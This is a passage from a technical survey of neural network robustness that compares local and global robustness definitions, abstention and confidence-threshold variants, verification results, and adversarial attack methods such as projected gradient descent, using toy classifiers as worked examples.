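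The converse does not hold. A confidence that is flat except for one rise of 0.05 over a distance of 0.0001 satisfies Definition 2 with a delta of 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.06. But its Lipschitz constant is 500, which gives a limit of Lδ = 50 on the change, and that is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Definition 2 limits the size of a change over short distances but not its steepness. When a Lipschitz requirement applies within a fixed radius of every input, the choice of radius doesn't matter. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this requirement is equivalent to ordinary Lipschitz continuity, since a long distance can be covered in short steps. The equivalence fails if the requirement applies at only one input. For example, the function that equals x at rational numbers and 0 elsewhere meets the requirement at 0 with L = 1, but it is discontinuous everywhere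 else.

Casadio and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in small networks for clothing images and traffic signs. The first limit allowed raw scores to change by at most 10 within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 of an image, which is essentially the hybrid definition. The second was a Lipschitz limit with L = 10 over the same distance. The verifier Marabou could confirm the first limit for 65.8% of clothing images and 24% of traffic signs after training with that limit, and for 100% and 97% after training with the Lipschitz limit. None of the networks met the Lipschitz limit at any image. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit's form, because the Lipschitz limit was also ten times stricter at a distance of 0.1, where it allowed a change of only 1.

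The choice of definition can depend on what the verification tool supports. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), the researchers could not include the input distance in the formula because of limitations in Marabou, so they checked a limit on the output change instead. A counterexample to this weaker property also refutes the Lipschitz property, but proving the weaker property does not establish the Lipschitz property.

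### The same labels with a different epsilon

An epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. The toy classifier's softmax confidences come from logits of 1 − 2x for A and 2x − 1 for B. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves every label and robust radius the same, but makes the largest logit change ten times as large.

| Logits multiplied by | Largest logit change (delta 0.1) | Logit lead at 0.7 | Largest softmax change (delta 0.1) | Softmax lead at 0.7 | Robust radius at 0.7 |
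|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0997 | 0.380 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.762 | 0.999 | 0.2 |

A developer could therefore meet any logit-based epsilon by shrinking the weights and biases of the last layer. Similarly, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its labels, accuracy or robustness to attack. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. Limiting a network's steepness to 1 evidently does not force its labels into any sensible pattern.

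The margin result removes this dependence for logits, because the lead grows with epsilon. In every row of the table, the logit lead is four times the largest logit change. But for softmax outputs, twice the largest change is 1.52 in the last row. A softmax lead cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the classifier assigns the same labels as before.

Logits also have a weakness. Adding 50x to both logits of the original classifier doesn't change its labels or softmax values, but it raises the largest logit change at a delta of 0.1 from 0.2 to 5.2. The larger logit's lead at x = 0.7 is still 0.8, which is now too small for the margin result to apply. Limiting the change in the difference between two logits avoids this problem, and Brau and colleagues mention a derivation of their radius that does this.

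In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) fix delta and look for the smallest epsilon they can prove for each output. For two of the ten outputs of one MNIST network, they proved epsilons of 1.521 and 1.175 at an L-infinity delta of 2/255. These values guarantee that no change within delta can reverse the order of those two scores on any image where they differ by more than 2.696, the sum of the two epsilons, but by themselves they do not show whether the network is robust.

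### A restatement that subtracts labels

Zhang and colleagues write the global condition differently from Katz and colleagues. They call a model h ε-globally-robust if, for any x and x′,

$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) - h(x') \le \varepsilon$$

Earlier in their survey, h(x) is the predicted label. Under that definition, the formula subtracts one label from another, which has no meaning for labels such as "cat" and "truck". Digit labels can be subtracted, but the result depends on how the classes happen to be numbered. With an epsilon of 1, the prediction may change from 3 to 4 but not from 3 to 8, although a 3 looks more like an 8. With an epsilon below 1, the predicted label may never change between nearby inputs, which is the requirement that no useful classifier can meet.

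The formula makes sense if h(x) is a score. The absolute value is then unnecessary, because the condition covers each pair of inputs in both orders. No region is specified, so the condition presumably applies to the whole input space. But the formula also omits "for every label", so a reader might take h(x) to be the top score. In the toy classifier, the top score is 0.5498 at both 0.45 and 0.55, so under this reading h(x) does not change between these two inputs, even though their labels differ.

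Wang and colleagues repeat the formula in their survey of robustness assessment and report that researchers have no agreed definition of global robustness. Their list of symbols defines the function's output as the probability of a class, which fixes the global condition. But they use the same symbol in their local condition, F(x) = F(x′), which would then require a probability to stay constant throughout the ball. Definition 2 is safer because it uses different symbols for scores and labels.

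### Whether score changes matter for a classifier

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) also subtract the outputs of a function that returns classes, but their main objection applies to Definition 2 as Katz and colleagues wrote it. They call conditions on output values "uninteresting" for tasks such as image classification, because two inputs may have similar scores and still get different classes. They prefer to require the same label for every pair of nearby inputs, and they prove that only constant classifiers satisfy this on real-valued inputs.

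The inputs 0.49 and 0.51 fairly illustrate the objection. Someone who acts only on the label gains nothing from knowing that the scores were close. But the margin result shows that limiting how much the scores change also guarantees that the label stays the same at every input with a sufficient lead. This answers the objection when epsilon is small compared with typical leads.

When epsilon is too large for that, the objection still holds. In the clothing network that Casadio and colleagues trained with the Lipschitz limit, scores changed by at most 10 around every image they checked, but Marabou could confirm a stable, correct label for only 34% of the images. In the traffic sign network, scores stayed within that limit around 97% of the images, and Marabou could confirm the label for 4.5%. A score limit of 10 guarantees the label only where the top score leads the next by more than 20,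 so a network can pass the score test almost everywhere and still have labels that are easy to change.

Casadio and colleagues nevertheless prefer to limit changes in scores. They imagine a network that labels an image as a 7 with 85% confidence. Under both kinds of definition, a drop to 83% is acceptable and a drop to 45% that changes the label to 9 is a failure. The results differ when the confidence starts at 51%. A drop to 49% then fails the label-based definition because the label changes, even though the confidence has barely moved. A jump to 91% passes because the label stays the same, even though the confidence has risen sharply for no good reason. In their view, the label-based definition gives the wrong result in both cases. The jump to 91% matters less to a user who never looks at the confidence, but it matters a lot in a system that sends uncertain images to a person for review.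 They concede that label-based robustness is easier to interpret, since it has no second parameter to choose.

### Networks with numerical outputs

The objection does not apply to a network whose output is a quantity, because there are no labels to keep stable and epsilon is in the units of the output. An engineer can therefore derive epsilon from what the machine tolerates. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* gives the example of adaptive cruise control, in which similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions. The paper's definition applies to one output at a time, over a box of inputs with a lower and upper limit for each dimension.

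Wang, Huang and Zhu do this for a simulated car that follows another. A network estimates the distance between the cars from a camera image, and a controller uses the estimate and the car's speed to set its acceleration. An analysis of the controller showed that the car stays within its safe range of distances and speeds if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. On unaltered images from the dataset, the network's largest error was 0.0730, which left 0.067 for errors due to changes in the image. The three proved that L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 change the estimate by at most 0.0568, so the total error is at most 0.1298.

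A local proof would not have been enough, because nobody knows in advance which images the camera will record, and verifying each one while driving would take too long. The safety conclusion still depends on the value 0.0730, which comes from a finite set of images and could be larger on others. Wang, Huang and Zhu also ran more than 1,000 minutes of simulation while attacking the images with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. With perturbations of 2/255, the error never exceeded 0.14. At 5/255 it sometimes did, though the car stayed safe, and at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

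## Why labels cannot be stable everywhere, and the definitions that respond

Local robustness has an obvious extension to all inputs, which compares labels instead of scores:

$$\forall x_1, x_2.\quad \|x_1 - x_2\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x_1) = N(x_2)$$

This is the condition that Izza and Marques-Silva prefer to limits on scores. But on a connected range of real-valued inputs, no classifier with two or more labels satisfies it for any delta above zero, however well it is trained. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) had stated the same condition five years earlier in *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel*, but called it only "almost impossible", because most networks have adversarial examples. Researchers have since changed the definition because the condition cannot be met. Some let the network decline to answer near a boundary, and others require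 a stable label only where the network is confident.

### Why some nearby pair always disagrees

Suppose a network gives inputs a and b different labels. We can divide the straight line from a to b into equal steps no longer than delta. If the condition held, the two ends of every step would have the same label, so a and b would too, which contradicts the assumption. At least one step must therefore have different labels at its ends. This is true however small delta is, because a smaller delta only means more steps. If the input region is connected but bends, the straight line may leave it, but a chain of short steps inside the region still links a to b.

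Izza and Marques-Silva also show that at least one point is not robust at any delta. Such a point can be found by repeatedly halving the line segment between a and b, each time keeping a half whose endpoints have different labels. These segments shrink to a single point, and every ball around it contains inputs with different labels.

The example is a linear classifier with one input, trained on five points. The inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, and the inputs 0.7 and 1 have label 1. The learned rule outputs 1 when 0.93199x − 0.64736 is at least zero, which puts the boundary at about x = 0.6946. It classifies all five training points correctly. The robust radius is 0.2946 at x = 0.4, only 0.0054 at x = 0.7, and zero at the boundary.

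The theorem assumes real-valued inputs. If pixel values instead change in fixed steps, the condition holds trivially when delta is smaller than one step, because no pixel can change. Once delta allows a step, the chain argument applies. Izza and Marques-Silva studied binarized networks, which are simple enough for fast logical solvers. In each of 13 such networks that other researchers had trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, they found two inputs that differ in a single pixel value and get different labels. Their search allowed any input, so these pairs may not look like digits or photographs.

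### What the theorem leaves standing

Izza and Marques-Silva draw two conclusions that do not follow from their argument: that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-constant classifier on real-valued inputs, and that competition results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect".

A local proof is about one stated point. In the paper's own example, every input within 0.005 of 0.7 has label 1, because the boundary lies just below 0.695, the lower end of that range. The paper treats a declaration of robustness based on this point as an error. The declaration would be wrong if it covered all inputs, but it is true for 0.7.

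In VNN-COMP, the competition they criticise, tools try to prove or refute local statements of this kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and that a typical property concerns one image and one delta. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property when the organisers run the network on it. A pair of inputs on either side of a boundary elsewhere in the input space would not qualify.

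The argument against certification depends on the order of two quantifiers, that is, on whether delta is chosen once for all inputs or separately for each. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee a constant prediction "within some set around" that input. Izza and Marques-Silva formalise this with a single delta for all inputs. In Cohen et al., the size of the set depends on the input and shrinks towards zero as the two leading labels become equally likely.

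Cohen and colleagues describe linear classifiers with two classes as "already certifiable", because the distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where w and b are the weights and the bias. The classifier with its boundary at 0.6946 is of this type, and the formula gives the radii of 0.2946 and 0.0054 above. The definition fails if "any input" includes the boundary point, where the radius is zero, but this flaw in the wording does not affect the certificates at other inputs.

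Their criticism applies more strongly to how people interpret the results. Testers usually take their points from a dataset, but a network in use may receive inputs much closer to a boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that testers can sample from the distribution of realistic inputs. They answer that a distribution inferred from a tiny fraction of the input space may be wrong, and that an unlikely input can still occur. Both points are reasons not to treat a robust accuracy of, say, 60% as a guarantee about the next input, but they don't invalidate a correct proof at a test image.

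### Boundaries that run through empty space

The chain argument works only if there are inputs all the way from a to b. If only certain inputs matter, and those from different classes are far apart, a classifier can put its boundaries in the gaps. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust at distance r on such data.

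The classifier assigns each input to the class whose region is nearest. An input in the data is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the correct class stays nearest.

Yang and colleagues tested whether real images of different classes are separated by measuring the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Their datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

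| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Typical delta in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, images of different classes are more than twice the usual delta apart, so the balls around them do not overlap. At a delta of 0.4, however, the balls around the two closest MNIST training digits of different classes do overlap, so no classifier can keep the correct label throughout both. This is the delta at which an earlier MNIST network had proofs that conflicted with human judgment.

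These measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and adding images can reduce the smallest distance but not increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown perfect robustness on the underlying distribution, but expect close pairs to be too rare to matter much on test sets. Their theorem also assumes that the region of each class is known, which it never is in practice. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against inferring from the existence of a robust classifier that a training algorithm can find one. It constructs a family of tasks in which the sign of one input always gives the label, so a perfectly accurate classifier is easy to learn. A perfectly robust classifier also always exists for these tasks, but finding one that is both accurate and robust is harder.

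Separation therefore gives reason to hope for robust networks, but it does not give a verifier a condition to check. Restricting the plain condition to meaningful images would require a formal description of those images, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that such a description generally does not exist. The definitions below apply to the whole input space instead.

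### Letting the network abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a label ⊥, which means that the network declines to answer. Their definition is

$$\forall x_1, x_2.\quad \|x_1 - x_2\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1) = \bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2) = \bot$$

where F includes the new label. Two nearby inputs can no longer get different ordinary labels, so a band of abstentions has to separate the regions of any two classes.

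To decide when to abstain, Leino and colleagues use upper limits on the Lipschitz constants of the logits. Let j be the top label, yᵢ the logit of label i, and Kᵢ an upper limit on that logit's Lipschitz constant. The new label gets the score

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\big( y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\delta \big)$$

An input change of size δ can lower the top logit j by at most Kⱼδ and raise a rival logit i by at most Kᵢδ. The network therefore adds (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)δ to each rival logit and takes the largest result as y⊥. If the top logit exceeds y⊥, no rival can overtake it within δ, and the network returns the top label. Otherwise, it abstains.

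In the toy classifier with its boundary at 0.5, the logits 1 − 2x and 2x − 1 both have a Lipschitz constant of 2. At a delta of 0.1, the network outputs a label only where one logit exceeds the other by more than (2 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.4. The gap at x is |4x − 2|, so the network rejects inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, which are exactly those within 0.1 of the boundary.

Leino and colleagues prove that a rule built for half of delta is enough to satisfy the definition. If the network answers at two inputs that are delta apart, both answers must match the original classifier's label at the midpoint, so they agree. For the toy classifier, rejecting inputs from 0.45 to 0.55 is enough.

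A network that always abstains satisfies the definition, so any claim to satisfy it needs to be reported with certified robust accuracy. Leino and colleagues treat every abstention as a mistake during training, which pushes the network towards small Lipschitz constants and large gaps between the top class's score and the others. Their MNIST network gave 63% of test digits correct labels that were provably stable within an L2 distance of 1.58.

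The network abstains more often when the proven Lipschitz limits are looser. If someone could prove only that the toy classifier's constants are at most 6, the network would reject everything from 0.2 to 0.8. Limits that hold over the whole input space can be much looser than local ones, since a network can be much flatter around a given image than at its steepest point. However, Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of points that local limits can certify, some other classifier gives the same labels and certifies them all with one global limit. They add that training may not find this classifier.

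Recent results suggest that making a network certifiably robust still lowers its accuracy substantially. Of the networks that *LipNeXt* (2026) compares, the one with the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 108/255 dates from 2022. It certifies 49.0% of images and labels 71.6% of unaltered ones correctly, whereas the ordinary network that Bastani and colleagues tested in 2016 had 91.31% accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 2025 network labels 41.2% of unaltered images correctly and certifies between 12.1% and 29.0%, depending on the distance.

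Limits that are too low cause a worse problem, because the network then gives a label where it should abstain. With assumed constants of 1 instead of 2, the toy classifier would reject only inputs from 0.45 to 0.55 and would wrongly certify the label at 0.44 as stable for changes of up to 0.1. Brau and colleagues note that the power method, a common way of estimating these constants, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a limit that is too low. They also describe a formal check of the code that Leino and colleagues released, which found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance for an even larger share of the digits.

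*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a system able to reject attacks at distance δ can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks at distance δ/2 without rejecting anything. Given an altered input, the new classifier searches the ball of radius δ/2 around it for any input that the original system accepts, and returns that input's label. The search succeeds because the ball contains the unaltered input, which the system accepts. Any input it finds is within δ of the unaltered one, and the system labels every input it accepts within that distance correctly, so the returned label is correct.

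The search is far too slow for practical use, but it can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 defences that detect adversarial examples and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. This makes the reported detection rates hard to believe, though it does not prove them wrong.

### Requiring stability only from confident labels

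Another response keeps the classifier unchanged and exempts inputs that it classifies with low confidence. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early version for programs that detect spam or malicious websites. If the classifier rates an input as malicious with a probability of at least, say, 0.98, no change to the input's "low-cost" features may make the classifier label it benign. A low-cost feature is one that an attacker can alter with trivial effort, such as the name of a function on a web page that secretly mines cryptocurrency. The property covers only changes from malicious to benign, because an attacker gains nothing by making a benign input look malicious.

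Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, extended the idea to all labels and to small changes in every feature. Write conf(x) for the softmax value of the top label at x. A network is globally robust for a threshold τ if

$$\forall x, x'.\quad \|x - x'\| \le \delta \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x')$$

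Later work calls this definition asymmetric, because it sets a threshold for x but not for x′. The definition assumes that a good network has low confidence near its decision boundaries. Feng and colleagues ran experiments that support this as a tendency. When they verified an ACAS Xu network at 100 random inputs and five values of delta, counterexamples tended to occur where the top two scores were close. The MNIST digits with the smallest gaps between scores were hard even for people to read.

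In the toy classifier, 0.4 and 0.6 are the inputs farthest from the boundary whose balls of radius 0.1 still reach it, and the confidence at both is 0.599. The asymmetric definition therefore holds for every threshold from 0.599 upwards. It fails at a threshold of 0.58, for example, because x = 0.59 gets label B with confidence 0.589, while x = 0.49, which is 0.1 away, gets label A.

As with the (delta, epsilon) definition, one global proof covers every new input. If the network's confidence on an input is above τ, every input within delta of it gets the same label. So if an attacker has altered the input by delta or less, the original gets that label too.

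Athavale and colleagues tested small networks on four datasets about people. For the network that classifies bank customers as good or bad credit risks, they found counterexamples for confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property for thresholds above 0.75, even at large input distances. They proved the other three networks robust for thresholds above 0.5, but these proofs may be less informative. In a network with two labels, the winning label always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties. The definition then reduces to the plain condition, which only a classifier that is constant on each connected part of its input space can satisfy. A network proved robust just above 0.5 could be nearly constant in this sense, or its confidence could rise very slowly away from its decision boundaries.

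A high threshold can also make the definition trivial to satisfy. The toy classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.881, so it satisfies the definition trivially at τ = 0.9, as does a network that always abstains. Anyone who states a threshold should therefore also report the share of realistic inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds it.

### The lowest threshold that works

A network that satisfies the asymmetric definition at one threshold also satisfies it at every higher one, because raising the threshold only exempts more inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define the minimal globally robust bound as the lowest threshold at which the network satisfies the definition. This bound gives more information about a network than a yes-or-no check at one threshold, much as the robust radius gives more information about a point than a check at one delta.

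They measure confidence in a label c as its lead in raw scores:

$$C(x, c) = D(x)_c - \max_{c' \ne c} D(x)_{c'}$$

where D(x) is the list of logits. For each label, the bound is the smallest τ such that every input with C(x, c) ≥ τ keeps label c under every permitted change. For the toy classifier at a delta of 0.1, it is 0.4, the lead at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 (strictly, any lead above 0.4 is enough). The margin result for the (delta, epsilon) definition provides an upper limit on this bound, since a lead of 2ε in logits guarantees a stable label. In this example the limit is exact, because the largest logit change is 0.2.

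With two labels, a logit lead of 0.4 always means a softmax confidence of 0.599. With more labels, the confidence depends on all the scores, not just the lead. In a ten-label network, a lead of 2 can give a confidence as low as 0.45, if the other nine labels are tied, or close to 0.88, if eight of them score far below the runner-up. A threshold on one measure therefore cannot be converted into a threshold on the other without knowing all the scores when there are more than two labels.

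This definition can also cover changes that aren't limited by a norm, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen include shifting an image, making it brighter or covering part of it. A targeted version forbids only changing the network's label to a chosen one, so a designer can accept a dog being relabeled as a cat but not as a truck. The main drawback is that the definition covers every possible input. If a network confidently labels a noise image as a 2 and a small change alters that label, the bound for 2 must exceed the network's confidence on the noise image. The bound for real handwriting might be much lower.

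### When both labels must be confident

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, by largely the same group as the 2024 definition, argues that the asymmetric version can be too strict. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with a confidence of 95%, and changing a few pixels makes it "cat" at 60%. The asymmetric definition counts this as a failure at a threshold of 80%. But a system that ignores labels below 80% would reject the altered photograph or send it to a person, so the wrong label would do no harm. The paper therefore proposes a symmetric definition:

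$$\forall x, x'.\quad \|x - x'\| \le \delta \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x) > \tau \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x') > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x')$$

Every network that satisfies the asymmetric definition at some threshold also satisfies the symmetric one at that threshold, but the reverse is not always true. The toy classifier satisfies the symmetric definition at thresholds of 0.550 and above, where 0.550 is its confidence at the inputs 0.45 and 0.55. Any two inputs with different labels and confidences above 0.550 are more than 0.1 apart.

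If a label with confidence at or below the threshold counts as an abstention, the symmetric definition is the same as Leino and colleagues' definition, with the threshold deciding when to abstain. Like theirs, it permits an attacker to turn an input the system would reject into one it accepts with the wrong label, which the asymmetric definition forbids. The argument about the dog covers only attacks that start from a confident input. An attacker may instead start from a dog at 60%, which the system would have sent to a person, and turn it into a cat at 95%, which the system accepts. In the toy classifier with a threshold of 0.550, the input 0.47 has label A and is rejected, while 0.56, only 0.09 away, is accepted as B.

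| Rule applied to the toy classifier at delta 0.1 | Rejected inputs | Share accepted | Can a rejected input become an accepted one with a different label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-based abstention for the full delta | 0.4 to 0.6 | 80% | No |
| Asymmetric definition, τ = 0.599 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 80% | No |
| Lipschitz-based abstention for half of delta | 0.45 to 0.55 | 90% | Yes |
| Symmetric definition, τ = 0.550 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 90% | Yes |

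Under all four rules, an attacker can still alter an accepted input so that the network rejects it. This may be harmless when a person reviews the rejected cases, but a car that needs an answer immediately can't wait for a review. The symmetric version seems reasonable when rejecting an input does little harm and the network labels most unaltered inputs confidently. If attackers can choose which borderline inputs to alter, the asymmetric version is safer.

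### Networks that are confidently wrong

Confidence-based definitions work best if confidence falls well before a boundary. ReLU networks are continuous, so the top two labels tie at a boundary and neither has a softmax value above 0.5 there. But continuity does not limit how quickly confidence rises away from the boundary. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 1,000 raises its confidence at the input 0.501 to 0.98 without moving the boundary. The asymmetric definition then needs a threshold that begins with 173 nines after the decimal point, which rounds to 1 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

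Real networks can show the same problem at practical thresholds. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was on average 97.6% confident in its mistakes, so at their delta of 0.25 it almost certainly fails the asymmetric definition at any threshold below 0.976. Athavale and colleagues adapted their definition to fairness by requiring the same label for people who differ in a sensitive attribute but are otherwise alike. Their network for COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, gave different labels to two such people who differed in ethnicity, and its confidence in at least one of the labels was above 0.99. They could prove this fairness property only at a threshold of 0.999.

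If a network is overconfident, a sound verifier either finds a violation or forces the threshold up until few inputs exceed it. The risk comes from choosing a threshold such as 0.95 because it sounds high and trusting every label above it without a proof. The abstention rule of Leino and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the lead with the network's steepness. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies both by 1,000, so the toy classifier still rejects exactly the inputs from 0.4 to 0.6.

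A network can satisfy any of these definitions and still be confidently wrong over a wide region because, like Definition 1, they compare the network's labels only with each other, not with the true class. Leino and colleagues penalise such mistakes in training, but their guarantee covers only the label's stability.

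## Searching for adversarial examples

Most published robustness figures are empirical robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a named attack has altered them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical of current practice. It reports a network's accuracy on unaltered images and then under five attacks, normally with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

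Attacks are appealing partly because they need no new labels. Testers apply the original image's label to the whole ball around it, so 10,000 labelled photographs provide the expected answers for an unlimited number of tests.

A successful attack is also easy to confirm by measuring the change to the input and running the network once. A bug in an attack can make it miss adversarial examples, but it cannot make a false one pass this check. A bug in a certification program is more dangerous because it can produce a false proof, as the errors in the code of Leino and colleagues did.

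Attacks also work on networks far too large for most proofs. One step of a typical attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a training step on one image, so a developer who can train a network usually has enough computing power to attack it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports attack results on 1,000 images for a network with 196.5 million parameters.

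Attacks give only upper bounds on the robust radius and on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower them. Attacks leave one CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench with 32.64% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt. But this network was built to be easy to verify, and it labels just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most networks on the leaderboard, no such proof shows how close the upper bound is to the true robust accuracy.

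### Why random noise is a poor substitute

It is simpler to add noise to the test images and count the errors, but the noise experiments of Szegedy and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. For a weighted sum of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels, the worst change had 28 times the effect of typical random changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If every weight has the same magnitude w, and random-sign noise moves each value up or down by δ on the toss of a coin, the two effects are

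$$\text{worst change} = 3072\,w\delta, \qquad \text{typical noise} = \sqrt{3072}\,w\delta \approx 55\,w\delta$$

The worst change moves the score about 55 times as far as typical noise of the same L-infinity size. If the noise is drawn uniformly from the whole ball, most input values change by less than δ, and the ratio rises to 96.

For example, suppose the score is the correct label's lead over its rival, which starts at 0.1, with w = 0.01 and δ = 8/255. The worst permitted change lowers the lead by 0.96, so an adversary needs only about a tenth of that change to reverse it. Random-sign noise typically moves the lead by 0.017 and would reverse it about once in 200 million draws. The tester would have to raise δ to about 46/255 for noise to reverse the lead one time in six.

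Searching works better than random sampling in deep networks as well as in weighted sums. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started attacks from random points in the balls around test images and tracked the loss, a number that rises as the network does worse on the correct label. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. Even on the straight line between the end points of two attacks, the loss was considerably higher than at a random point of the ball.

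### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). In their 2020 paper *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein called it the most popular method of testing adversarial robustness. For L-infinity changes, PGD works as follows.

1. Choose a loss. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's softmax value, which is 0.42 when that value is 0.66 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.
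2. Start at the original image or at a random point in the ball around it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, because L-infinity limits each pixel separately and nothing is saved by moving one pixel less than another. (In L2, the step follows the gradient itself.)
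5. If a pixel is now more than δ from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, return it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the label changes or the budget of steps runs out. If the label has not changed, start again from another random point.

One round of steps 3 to 5 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

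where L is the loss, y is the correct label and Π is the projection. The attack climbs the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. The single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case with one step of size δ from the original image.

A toy network with one input shows what the extra steps achieve. Suppose label A leads label B by 10|x − 0.54| − 0.2, which two ReLU nodes can compute. The network then outputs B between 0.52 and 0.56 and A elsewhere. Let the original input be 0.5 and δ be 0.1. At 0.5, A's lead shrinks as x rises, so the single-step method moves to 0.6, where A is ahead by 0.4, and finds no adversarial example. PGD with a step of 0.025 moves to 0.525, where B is ahead, so it finds one. But PGD with a step of 0.1 moves to 0.6, where the slope is reversed, then back to 0.5, and repeats this until it runs out of steps.

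The number of steps means little without the step size. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, each step is a tenth of delta, so 20 steps are just enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other.

Restarts matter because the loss can have many separate peaks inside one ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the loss was very similar at all of them, with no high outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, though they acknowledged that isolated higher ones might exist.

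Later results for their own CIFAR-10 network support the conjecture. They trained it on images altered by PGD and reported 46% accuracy under attack at 8/255. RobustBench now lists a network from the paper at 44.04%. Years of stronger attacks have therefore lowered the figure by only about two points, while other networks' figures have fallen much further.

### Smallest changes and query-only attacks

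A PGD run tests one delta. A minimum-distance attack searches for the nearest input with a different label, and the distance it finds is an upper bound on the robust radius. In the toy network, PGD's success at 0.525 shows that the radius is at most 0.025. A minimum-distance attack would move back towards 0.5 until it reached the boundary at 0.52, which gives the exact radius, 0.02.

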